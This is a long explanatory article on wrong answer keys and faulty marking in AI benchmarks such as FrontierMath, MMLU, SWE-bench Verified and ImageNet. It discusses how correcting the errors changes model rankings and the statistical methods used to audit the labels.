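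In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. The share corrected or removed was similar in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300) and Tier 4 (19 of 50).

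*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the Epoch AI newsletter that announced the release, reports that model rankings are "similar, but scores are higher across the board". Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter doesn't quantify how similar the rankings are, so this is weaker evidence than a rank correlation would be, but it comes from the organisation that ran the models on both versions.

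The way FrontierMath is marked may explain why the models' order held despite such a high error rate. If a problem's recorded answer is a wrong twelve-digit number, a model will almost never produce it unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Every model that solves the problem loses a mark, and the others gain nothing. If faulty problems are spread evenly over easy and hard ones, every model loses about the same fraction of its marks. For example, if every fault in Tiers 1–3 made the recorded answer unreachable, a model able to solve 80% of the problems would score about 46%, and one able to solve 60% would score about 34%. The order would stay the same, but the lead would shrink from 20 points to 11 or 12. Correcting the answers would raise both scores and restore the lead.

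Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives before-and-after scores for two systems on Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and a Google system called AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to about 76%. The post attributes GPT-5.5's rise mostly to the corrections, which is hard to reconcile with the number of problems corrected. Epoch AI scores models on its unpublished Tier 4 problems, which numbered 48 before the update and 41 after, so GPT-5.5 went from about 17 correct answers to about 29. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.5 had solved at most about 17 of the others, so the corrections could account for the whole rise only if it then solved all 12. Some of the rise probably came from a new run or different settings.

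The order at the top of Tiers 1–3 isn't settled in any case. Digital Applied cites a secondary leaderboard that puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0%, each ±2 points. Fable 5 led by ten points on Tier 4, where each score had a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

#### A smaller correction that helped one developer's models

Earlier repairs to the same test affected models less evenly. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in January 2026. One had a faulty marking program. When Epoch AI marked the old answers again, five model settings gained a point, all of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two GPT-5.2 settings solved it.

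Two problems are worth about 4 percentage points on a 48-problem test, which is more than some of the leads people saw in its results. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI had earlier reported that GPT-5 Pro's record score of 13% beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a difference it said was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro was one of the models that gained a problem in January.

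The FrontierMath correction probably helped only OpenAI's models because GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models on these problems at the time, and only strong models solve any Tier 4 problems. A wrong answer key on a very hard problem mainly lowers the scores of the leading models, which makes their lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI also reran the misstated problem only on models that scored above 10%, so weaker models had no chance to gain. The result may look suspicious because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but the strength of its models is a simpler explanation.

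### Multiple-choice tests

Researchers have audited MMLU, a 57-subject exam, several times. In 2024 Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of its questions had errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Their corrected version is called MMLU-Redux.

The latest audit is a preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remained unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29 were new.

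In one question, someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

Correcting the errors found in the preprint raises the score of each of the 12 models it tested by about 1.1 points and leaves their order unchanged. All 12 gave the same answer to each of these questions, so each gains the same 61 marks (in the other two resolved cases, the shared answer was wrong as well as the key). The preprint argues that wrong keys weaken comparisons between models, but its search looked for questions where every model gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Such a search finds only errors that don't affect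 the ranking of the models used in it. Those errors could still affect a comparison with an older model or with human test-takers.

Label errors can reorder the 12 models only on questions where the models disagree. MMLU-Redux corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and on 34 of those 85 all the models gave the same answer instead of the published key. On the other 51, about 0.9% of all the questions, at least one model agreed with the wrong key or chose some other answer. If a few models had memorised the published key, they would gain only on these 51. Because one wrong label can shift a lead by at most two marks, these errors can't reverse a lead of more than 1.9 percentage points. Leading models on MMLU are often closer than that.

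*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice tests for three faults other than wrong answer keys: questions that appear word for word online, answer choices that give the answer away, and bad writing. The writing checklist had 19 rules that educators apply to exams, such as putting numerical options in order and avoiding "none of the above". Nearly half the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were online. Every question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that a model helped to write, broke at least two of the writing rules.

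Models scored higher on questions that were available online and lower on badly written ones. Discarding the badly written questions changed the models' rankings by more than chance would. Most of the other audits did not check whether the ranking changes they found were larger than chance would produce.

The judge, GPT-5, may have discarded many sound questions. On questions from these kinds of tests, it agreed with human annotators about writing errors 81% of the time, but always answering "no error" would have agreed 74% of the time, because most questions don't break any given rule. A question can also break a rule and still have a correct answer key, so this result concerns the quality of questions more than label errors. Balepur and colleagues also found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model, has some implausible options and some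 questions with more than one right answer.

### Coding tests

When a program marks the answers, a fault in that program has the same effect as a wrong label. In SWE-bench, models have to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects, and each project's own tests determine whether they succeeded. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works equally well, for example because a test calls a new function by a name that isn't in the bug report.

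In August 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems. They judged that the bug report was too vague in 38% of them, and that the tests might reject a valid solution in 61%. OpenAI kept 500 problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified. The best public result for GPT-4o was 16% on SWE-bench and 33% on the new set. That rise reflects both the removal of flawed problems and an easier test, because problems with vague reports and unfair tests are also harder to solve.

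OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not reliably solve them, and found material faults in 59.4%. That share can't be assumed for the other 362 problems, which o3 could solve. Still, the faulty problems they found numbered 82, or 16% of the whole test. The best models then scored about 80%, so faulty problems may have accounted for most of those they still failed.

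OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original repairs or details of the problem text for some tasks, which means they had seen them in training. This makes the faulty tests worse than random errors. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the bug report, a model that has memorized the original repair can pass, while one that is better at programming but hasn't memorized it will fail. OpenAI recommended moving to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but did not repair the 82 problems and rank the models again, so it is unknown how much the faults changed the ranking.

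Jatin Ganhotra, who has analysed SWE-bench results, has called for an audit trail behind every leaderboard. Epoch AI's changelog shows why that would help. It lists how the two faulty problems affected each model, so a reader can work out that GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose by two problems in January 2026 even though the model had not changed. The version 2 notice gives the number of problems that changed but not which models gained as a result.

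### Why some rankings held and others did not

The table compares the cases with known error counts. The score changes for BIRD and MMLU are calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Items reviewed | Found faulty | Effect on scores | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD sample | 100 | 48 | average up 8 points | correlation of 0.32 with the old order |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | up for all models | "similar" |
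| MMLU, unanimous disputes | 69 | 63 | up 1.1 points for each of 12 models | none |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | not rescored | unknown |

A test's error rate doesn't predict how much its rankings will change when the errors are corrected. BIRD and FrontierMath had error rates within a few points of each other. GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, had a far lower error rate, but its rankings still changed sharply. According to Stanford AI Lab, researchers found 88 faulty questions among about 1,300, and correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 up to second place. Leading models get well over 90% of GSM8K right, so only a few dozen questions separate the top of the table from the bottom. Errors in 7% of the questions are more than enough to hide the true order, even if they are random.

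How close the models' scores are therefore matters more to the ranking than the error rate alone. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the leading models in June were about 10 points apart, and the systems in Digital Applied's table scored from 56% to 88%. On BIRD, 14 of 16 agents scored within 11 points of each other, and nine of those 14 were different software built around GPT-4o. That crowding explains part of the contrast between the two tests, and it would have made BIRD's ranking fragile with any sort of error.

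Crowding can't account for CHESS overtaking Contextual-SQL, though. Random errors shrink a lead, so correcting them should widen it, but Contextual-SQL's 11-point lead became a 10-point deficit. Systematic errors can cause such a reversal, and agents could make the same kinds of mistakes that annotators made on BIRD. A language model can forget to count each item only once as easily as an annotator can, and its wrong query can then be marked correct. On FrontierMath, a model gains from a wrong reference answer only if it repeats the author's mistake exactly, so the errors act like random ones, whatever caused them.

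When a test in SWE-bench Verified rejects valid repairs, it lowers the score of every model that would have solved the problem fairly, while models that have memorized the original repair still pass. How much the ranking changes when such tests are corrected therefore depends on how unevenly the models were exposed to the answers, which their developers rarely disclose.

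## Finding label errors with models, and telling them from hard questions

Most of the audits of language, coding and mathematics tests began with items where a model's answer differed from the answer key. This saves money, because people then check only those items. But a model's answer can differ from the key because the key is wrong or because the question is too hard for the model, and the two cases look the same in a table of scores. The search can also bias the result, since the models used to find the errors are often the ones that are ranked on the corrected test.

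### Test sets built from models' failures

When the best models score close to 100% on a test, developers often build a harder one with a failure screen, a rule that keeps only the examples that chosen models get wrong. ImageNet-A began as web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-Hard holds 10,980 images that CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, got wrong in each of 324 crops. Such a screen can also keep easy images with wrong labels, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them, but the builders assume that the surviving images are hard.

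Guo measured how often this happens by selecting the images in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that classifiers got wrong and looking up their ReImageNet labels. The classifiers came from a pool of 103 published models. Wrong labels make up 11.1% of the whole set, but 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis got wrong.

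A short formula explains the jump:

error share among survivors = overall error share × share of label errors that survive ÷ share of all images that survive.

ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 48,912 images, of which 5,410 (11.1%) had a wrong label. The strictest screen let through 1,833 of the 48,912 images (3.75%). About 1,120 of those had wrong labels, which is 20.7% of all the label errors. About 61% of the images that got through were therefore mislabelled (11.1% × 20.7% ÷ 3.75%). About 715 of the 43,502 correctly labelled images also got through, or 1.6%, so a mislabelled image was more than 12 times as likely to get through as a correctly labelled one.

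Few of the other surviving images were suitable for a hard test. In 26% of cases, the label was right but the image also showed other ImageNet objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could identify.

Filtering with stronger models doesn't solve this. About 18% of AlexNet's mistakes are on mislabeled images, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A screen that uses today's best models may therefore start with a larger share of label errors than older screens did.

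Guo found that each time the share of images that every classifier misses halves, the share of label errors among them grows by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to the supervised classifiers predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It did worse on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, where it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers missed would have wrong labels, and 67% did. Test-set builders can use the curve as a warning, but they have to check a sample of the images that every classifier missed to learn the actual error rate.

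#### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check those labels against ReImageNet. For 32% of those images, none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct. ImageNet-Hard's makers had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

ImageNet-A does not seem to have an unusually high rate of label errors. A volunteer who saw no model's answers judged 200 of its photographs and could decide on 140, of which 10% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% in ImageNet. After the ResNet-50 screen, people had picked out clear photographs, which presumably removed many errors. The screen also let the ResNet-50 choose among only 200 categories instead of 1,000. When Guo imitated this restriction on ImageNet, fewer images survived, but the share of label errors among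 them barely changed. The evidence is thin, though, because the volunteer could not decide on 60 photographs, so the error rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changed the ranking only slightly. On the 4,767 images that show at least one ImageNet category, the best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The new labels made about a quarter of its wrong answers right and 13% of its right answers wrong. None of the top ten models moved more than two places. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of all 103 models was 0.93, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

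Removing the doubtful images changed the models' ranking more. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 whose label both ReaL and ReImageNet confirmed as the only correct one. Thirty-six models that had not been used to select the images averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. One of them moved eight places in the ranking. With 444 images, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain part of that move.

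A strict screen for label errors misses those where at least one model gave the recorded wrong answer, as does the search for MMLU questions on which all 12 models rejected the key. On ImageNet, the strict screen missed four fifths of the label errors, and at least one classifier was wrongly marked correct on each of them.

### Questions that weaker models get right

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can also use the questions on which models disagree. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from who answered what correctly. Strong test-takers should do better than weak ones even on a very hard question. If weak models match the answer key on a question more often than strong ones do, the key may be wrong.

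Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a detector. They model the chance that a model of ability θ matches the key as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance for a very weak model is c, and the chance for an arbitrarily strong one is d. A sound question should have d close to 1. The detector fits the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the question if the second curve fits better.

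Suppose 50 weak and 50 strong models answer a question, and 35 of the weak ones match the key but only 5 of the strong ones do. With d = 1 the curve can't fall as ability rises, so the best fit is a flat line at 40%. With d = 0 the curve can fall from 70% to 10%, matching the answers. The average log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve fits better, is −0.67 for the flat line and −0.47 for the falling curve. The difference of +0.20 is the question's score, and the question goes on the list.

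Land and Bikel applied this to 20,986 questions from seven tests, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Three of the tests are multiple-choice exams. In the other four, a model picks the best of several replies to a prompt. The detector flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective (had no clear best answer), compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Excluding subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong label.

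A much simpler rule, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% on the same measure. Most of the useful information is therefore in the strong models' disagreements with the key. The detector also needs many models, as its precision on the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

The study's main weakness is that all these figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each label was wrong after reading other models' arguments on both sides. If strong models share a misconception, they will disagree with a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may well judge that label wrong too. Dropping GPT-5.4's own answers from the data left the list almost unchanged, but doing so doesn't remove a bias that many models share.

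The detector can also mistake a hard question for a faulty one. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam whose answers experts had validated. On these questions, weak models guess and are sometimes right, while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern. Land and Bikel treated all six keys as correct without having specialists recheck them, so a few might be wrong. They describe the detector's output as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

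The flagged questions can also help reveal when a model may have been fitted to a test. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' replies, matched the suspect labels on the reply-picking tests 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the tests, or tuned it until it scored well on them. Its answers alone can't show which, but label errors were raising its score in either case.

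### Labels that experts can settle, and labels that they can't

Some labels can't be checked against an authoritative source. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset consists of pairs of chatbot replies, and each label records which reply a human rater preferred. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited its test set of 8,552 pairs in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They had a language model estimate the probability of each recorded preference, first for the pair alone and then after an example from a similar pair. They flagged the 450 pairs whose probabilities shifted most unusually compared with their neighbours', and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each one alongside a similar pair that seemed to contradict it.

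Gemini found 191 wrong labels this way. It judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones, so the flags helped, though far less than in Land and Bikel's tests. Song and colleagues also gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges agreed on only 48% of the pairs, and all three confirmed 38 errors.

Three chat models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the whole test set, and on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed. This could mean that the test penalises models for choosing the better reply. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean that language models share preferences the human raters didn't have. Their audit included no new human judgements, so it can't show which explanation is right.

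*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, nearly all with numerical answers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

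This correction is much more convincing than the one for HH-RLHF, because the people who set the problems could rework the calculation and find their mistake. As on FrontierMath, a model is unlikely to match a wrong number by accident, so checking the problems where a very strong model's answer differs from the answer key should catch most errors in such a test. It would miss an error that the problem setters and the model both took from the same published formula.

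Astra failed only one problem, and all five systems in the study failed it. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues say that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question. They kept the problem because researchers face such imprecise problems. Whether the problem is hard or faulty depends on what the test should measure.

### How a correction can favour the model that guided it

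A correction can be unfair even if every changed label is right. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and 40 of a test's 1,000 labels are wrong. On 20 of these, A is right and B repeats the wrong label. On the other 20, B is right and A repeats the wrong label. The models tie under the published labels. If people review only the questions that A appears to get wrong, they fix only the first 20 errors. A gains 20 marks, B loses 20, and A leads by 4 percentage points.

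The audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness. Physicists reviewed questions from six tests. For the first four in the table, they reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of how the models had answered. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the corrections.

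| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
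| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first on four of the six tests before the audit and on all six afterwards. On PHYBench it rose from last of the three models to first.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. PHYBench's marking program compared formulas by their form, so it rejected P/(3√6) where the key had the equal expression √6P/18. Ansari and colleagues replaced the program with a language model that marked all three models' answers in the same way. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini on PHYBench is only 0.3 points. It may also simply be the strongest of the three. On CMT-Benchmark, where the selection can't have favoured any model, it led before and after the corrections, although its lead over Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.

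The size of the gains is harder to interpret. The physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions in HLE-Physics, and GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 86 in the run that selected them. Removing questions that a model fails raises its score even if the questions are sound. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%, which is more than the model reached. The higher score is therefore no evidence that the questions were faulty, and that claim depends on the physicists' judgement of each one. They blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 failures they reviewed on the first four tests. They didn't review the questions it passed, so nobody knows how many of its answers were marked correct because they matched a wrong answer key.

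Models can also influence the new labels. ImageNet annotators moved towards GPT-4o's answers once those were among their options. In the second pass over ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues show annotators the predictions of multimodal language models, the type of model that gained most from the first pass. They also warn that a test labelled by the models it evaluates may measure agreement with the labelling model more than ability.

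Guo's audit gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Three classifiers suggested alternative labels to two AI judges. The judges' corrections raised those classifiers' scores by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.7 for other top models. The judges called 38% of labels wrong when they saw the suggestions and 35% when they didn't. Both differences are small, but 0.9 points is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

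### Checks on the correction

Checking every question on which two finalists differ, whichever of them the key marks correct, removes the bias in the example of models A and B. With more models, though, the questions on which at least two disagree soon make up much of the test. The models' suggestions can also still sway the reviewers.

Blind review deals with that second problem because reviewers don't see any model's answer, but it is limited by what the reviewers know. Guo mixed 30 images with known answers into the volunteer's work. The volunteer reached a decision on 29 and never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet, correcting for this miss rate raises the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%, with a plausible range of 40% to 90%. In specialised fields, qualified reviewers are hard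 to find. Ansari and colleagues had no access to CritPt's official answers, so their physicists derived their own, but they lacked the specialists to do this for 14 of the 70 problems.

AI judges are cheaper, and a builder can test them on items whose true labels are known. Guo did this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, counting a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges flagged, and precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong. The first four rows use ReImageNet as the truth, and the last two use the volunteer's labels.

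| Images | Labels that were wrong | Judges' recall | Judges' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all missed | 51% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet images that pass ImageNet-Hard's screen | 49% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Hard's own ImageNet images | 32% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet-Hard's other images | 41% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.07 | 0.33 |

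On ImageNet's images, recall ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. On ImageNet-A the judges caught one of the 14 errors that the volunteer had found.

A builder who knows the judges' error rates can correct for them. The estimated share of wrong labels is (q − F) / (R − F), where q is the share of all labels that the judges call wrong, R is their recall, and F is the share of correct labels that they call wrong. In a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, the judges called 17% of the labels wrong. On random ImageNet images, R is 47% and F is about 3%, which gives an estimate of 32%, the correct figure. On ImageNet images that eight classifiers had missed, R is 66% and F is 14%, which gives an estimate of 6%, about a fifth of the correct figure. Testing a judge therefore helps only if the test cases closely resemble the items it will judge, and a builder can't easily confirm that without checking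 some of those items by hand.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged items is the most direct way to find out what a search has missed. In the HH-RLHF audit, the 18.4% fault rate among random pairs implies that about 1,570 labels in the whole test set are wrong by Gemini's standard. The flagged pairs contained about 140 (9%) of these. Without the random pairs, an audit that found 191 errors might have looked nearly complete.

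*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses models' predictions of which labels will need correcting to choose the sample of items that experts review. The method still gives a guaranteed range for the corrected score, and the guarantee holds no matter when the experts stop reviewing. It typically needed far fewer reviews than other methods with the same kind of guarantee. For cases where even that is too many, the paper offers a version that needs fewer reviews but depends on the accuracy of a statistical model of how labels get confused.

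Checking a random sample of unflagged items doesn't repair the missed errors, but it can show whether they matter. If experts check 200 of these items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged labels are wrong. Correcting a label can change the gap between two models by at most two marks, so the missed errors couldn't reverse a lead of more than 3 percentage points. For two models one point apart, the experts would need to check about 600 items and find no errors. These figures assume that the experts recognise every error they see. If they miss 29% of them, as Guo's volunteer did on the known cases, the samples have to be about 1.4 times as large.

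## Whether smaller models do better once labels are corrected

The 2021 study's most quoted claim is that smaller models may be the better choice when labels are noisy. This claim rests on 1,428 ImageNet photographs picked out by a ResNet-50, which also suggested the new labels.

The strongest argument that smaller models do better on corrected labels is that they learn fewer of the annotators' habits, such as labelling a soldier's portrait by the helmet. On this argument, a high-capacity model learns these habits along with the task because training rewards both equally, while a smaller model has only enough capacity for broad patterns that hold for most images. Imitating the annotators raises a model's score on the published labels but not on the corrected ones, which would explain why ResNet-18 beat NASNet by 82% to 66% on the correctable set.

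Northcutt and colleagues left open whether large models pick up the errors from their training labels or from tuning on the validation set. They also raised the possibility that large models are more sensitive to the change in labeling convention that comes from correcting the test labels but not the training labels.

These causes can be told apart by their effects. If the training labels are responsible, correcting them should help large models most. If tuning to particular images is responsible, the problem should disappear on new images. ImageNet-V2 provides evidence against tuning, because the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones on its new photographs. If the change of convention is responsible, large models should do worse under any new labelling rules, even ones no more accurate than the old.

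### The memorisation experiments

The capacity explanation draws on earlier work about how networks memorise wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on standard image sets after replacing some of the labels or images with random ones. The networks first learned patterns shared by many examples and later memorised the random labels. Fitting noisy data also took more capacity than fitting clean data.

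Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) measured memorisation as the information that a network's weights hold about the training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. They proved that keeping this quantity low limits how many wrong labels a network can memorise. To keep it low, they trained classifiers using a second network that never saw the labels.

*Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) adopted the capacity explanation for the correctable set, reasoning that bigger models learn wrong examples better. The experiments don't quite support this, because they concern wrong labels on training examples, and memorising a random wrong label doesn't help on a new photograph. The 34 classifiers had not trained on the images in the correctable set, so only errors that follow a pattern could have carried over. A labelling habit that affects thousands of images is such a pattern, and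 Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn patterns shared by many examples early, so a small network might well learn it too.

### Problems in the 2021 comparison

One objection to the study is that a model gives a single answer per image, so it can't match both the recorded label and the corrected one. NASNet repeated the recorded label on 19.6% of the images, so its accuracy on the corrected labels could be at most 80.4%. ResNet-18 repeated it on 6.5%, and this difference accounts for 13 of the 16 points between them on the corrected labels. NASNet's fall from 1st to 29th and ResNet-18's rise from 34th to 1st therefore mostly reflect the same fact, that NASNet repeated the recorded label more often.

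Northcutt and colleagues could reply that this is what matters, since repeating a wrong label is a mistake and NASNet made it three times as often. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine the order either. AlexNet repeated only 11.1% of the wrong labels and still came last, because on 30% of the images its answer matched neither the original label nor the corrected one.

A more serious objection is that an image entered the correctable set only if workers preferred the ResNet-50's suggestion to the recorded label. The ResNet-50 was therefore right, in the workers' judgement, about every image in the set, which gives an advantage to any model that resembles it. In Guo's audit, classifiers that had suggested labels gained only 0.9 points more than other top models, so a similar advantage would be far too small to explain a 16-point gap. However, the 12 models with the highest corrected accuracy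 all came from the PyTorch library. Seven designs appear in both PyTorch and Keras, and for six of them the PyTorch copy scored higher, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The cause could be that the ResNet-50 also came from PyTorch, or that the libraries trained their models or prepared their images differently. In either case, two models of the same size can differ by several points.

Comparing models from the same family and library removes some of these differences. The table lists the corrected accuracy of PyTorch models on the 1,428 images, ordered from smallest model to largest.

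| Family | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101, 152 | 82.4%, 72.6%, 73.7%, 72.0%, 70.5% |
| DenseNet-121, 169, 201, 161 | 72.5%, 72.6%, 71.2%, 70.7% |
| VGG-11, 13, 16, 19 | 70.4%, 69.5%, 71.4%, 72.3% |

Without ResNet-18, little of the effect remains. Accuracy falls by about 2 points from the smallest to the largest model among the other ResNets and among the DenseNets, and rises by about 2 points among the VGGs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The share of wrong labels that the models repeated did rise slightly with size among the other ResNets, from 13.2% for ResNet-34 to 15.3% for ResNet-152. Parameter count, the number of values a model adjusts in training, does not predict accuracy any better. A version of VGG-19 with about 144 million parameters ranked third on the corrected labels, while MobileNetV2, with about 3.5 million, ranked 22nd.

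The study's best-known example depends on ResNet-18, which is an outlier. It repeated half as many wrong labels as ResNet-34, though the two have the same basic design. Differences in capacity don't predict a gap of almost 10 points between these two models followed by almost no change across the next three.

Volkov and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on a ResNet-50's suggestions. Their annotators found 2,763 images that show a single ImageNet category other than the recorded one. Ten models predicted the correct category for 36% to 46% of these images, compared with 59% to 82% for the 34 older models on the 2021 correctable set. The two groups contain different models, but the selection of images probably explains much of the gap, because the 2021 set left out images whose correct label the ResNet-50 had missed.

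On these 2,763 images, the four supervised models, which trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 35.6% to 36.7%. Three SigLIP models, which learned from captioned web pictures, scored 42.6% to 43.7%, and three multimodal language models scored 45.7% to 46.1%. EVA-02, the best of the ten on the original labels, came last, and the giant version of SigLIP 2 scored slightly below the smaller one. Both results fit the 2021 pattern, but the differences within each group are only about one point, while the supervised models trail the other two groups by 6 to 10 points. The annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same type as SigLIP, which may have helped the SigLIP models.

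Larger models also kept their lead on the whole corrected ImageNet test set, so the case for smaller models depends on Northcutt and colleagues' estimates of when they would overtake larger ones on noisier datasets. Those estimates assume that the noisier datasets have the same kinds of errors as ImageNet, and that the models would behave as they do after training on ImageNet. But a company whose test labels are 20% wrong probably labelled its training data the same way. More training errors would give a large model more mistakes to learn, but they would also make it harder for a small model to learn the real pattern. The simulation changes only the test set, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

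### Word senses: large models that hadn't trained on the labels

On ImageNet, the best supervised models are both large and heavily exposed to the benchmark's labels, so the effects of size and exposure are hard to separate. In word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, the exposed systems are small. These specialised systems have a few hundred million parameters and train on SemCor, a collection of text in which people marked each word's sense. General language models are far larger and mostly learn the task from other text.

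Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, scored the same predictions against three answer keys: the standard key published in 2017, a correction from 2022, and their own further correction. For example, in a sentence about an old church standing among fields, the 2022 key labels "fields" as a wide open plain, while the new key labels it as enclosed farmland.

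| System | 2017 key | 2022 key | 2026 key | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | +6.5 |
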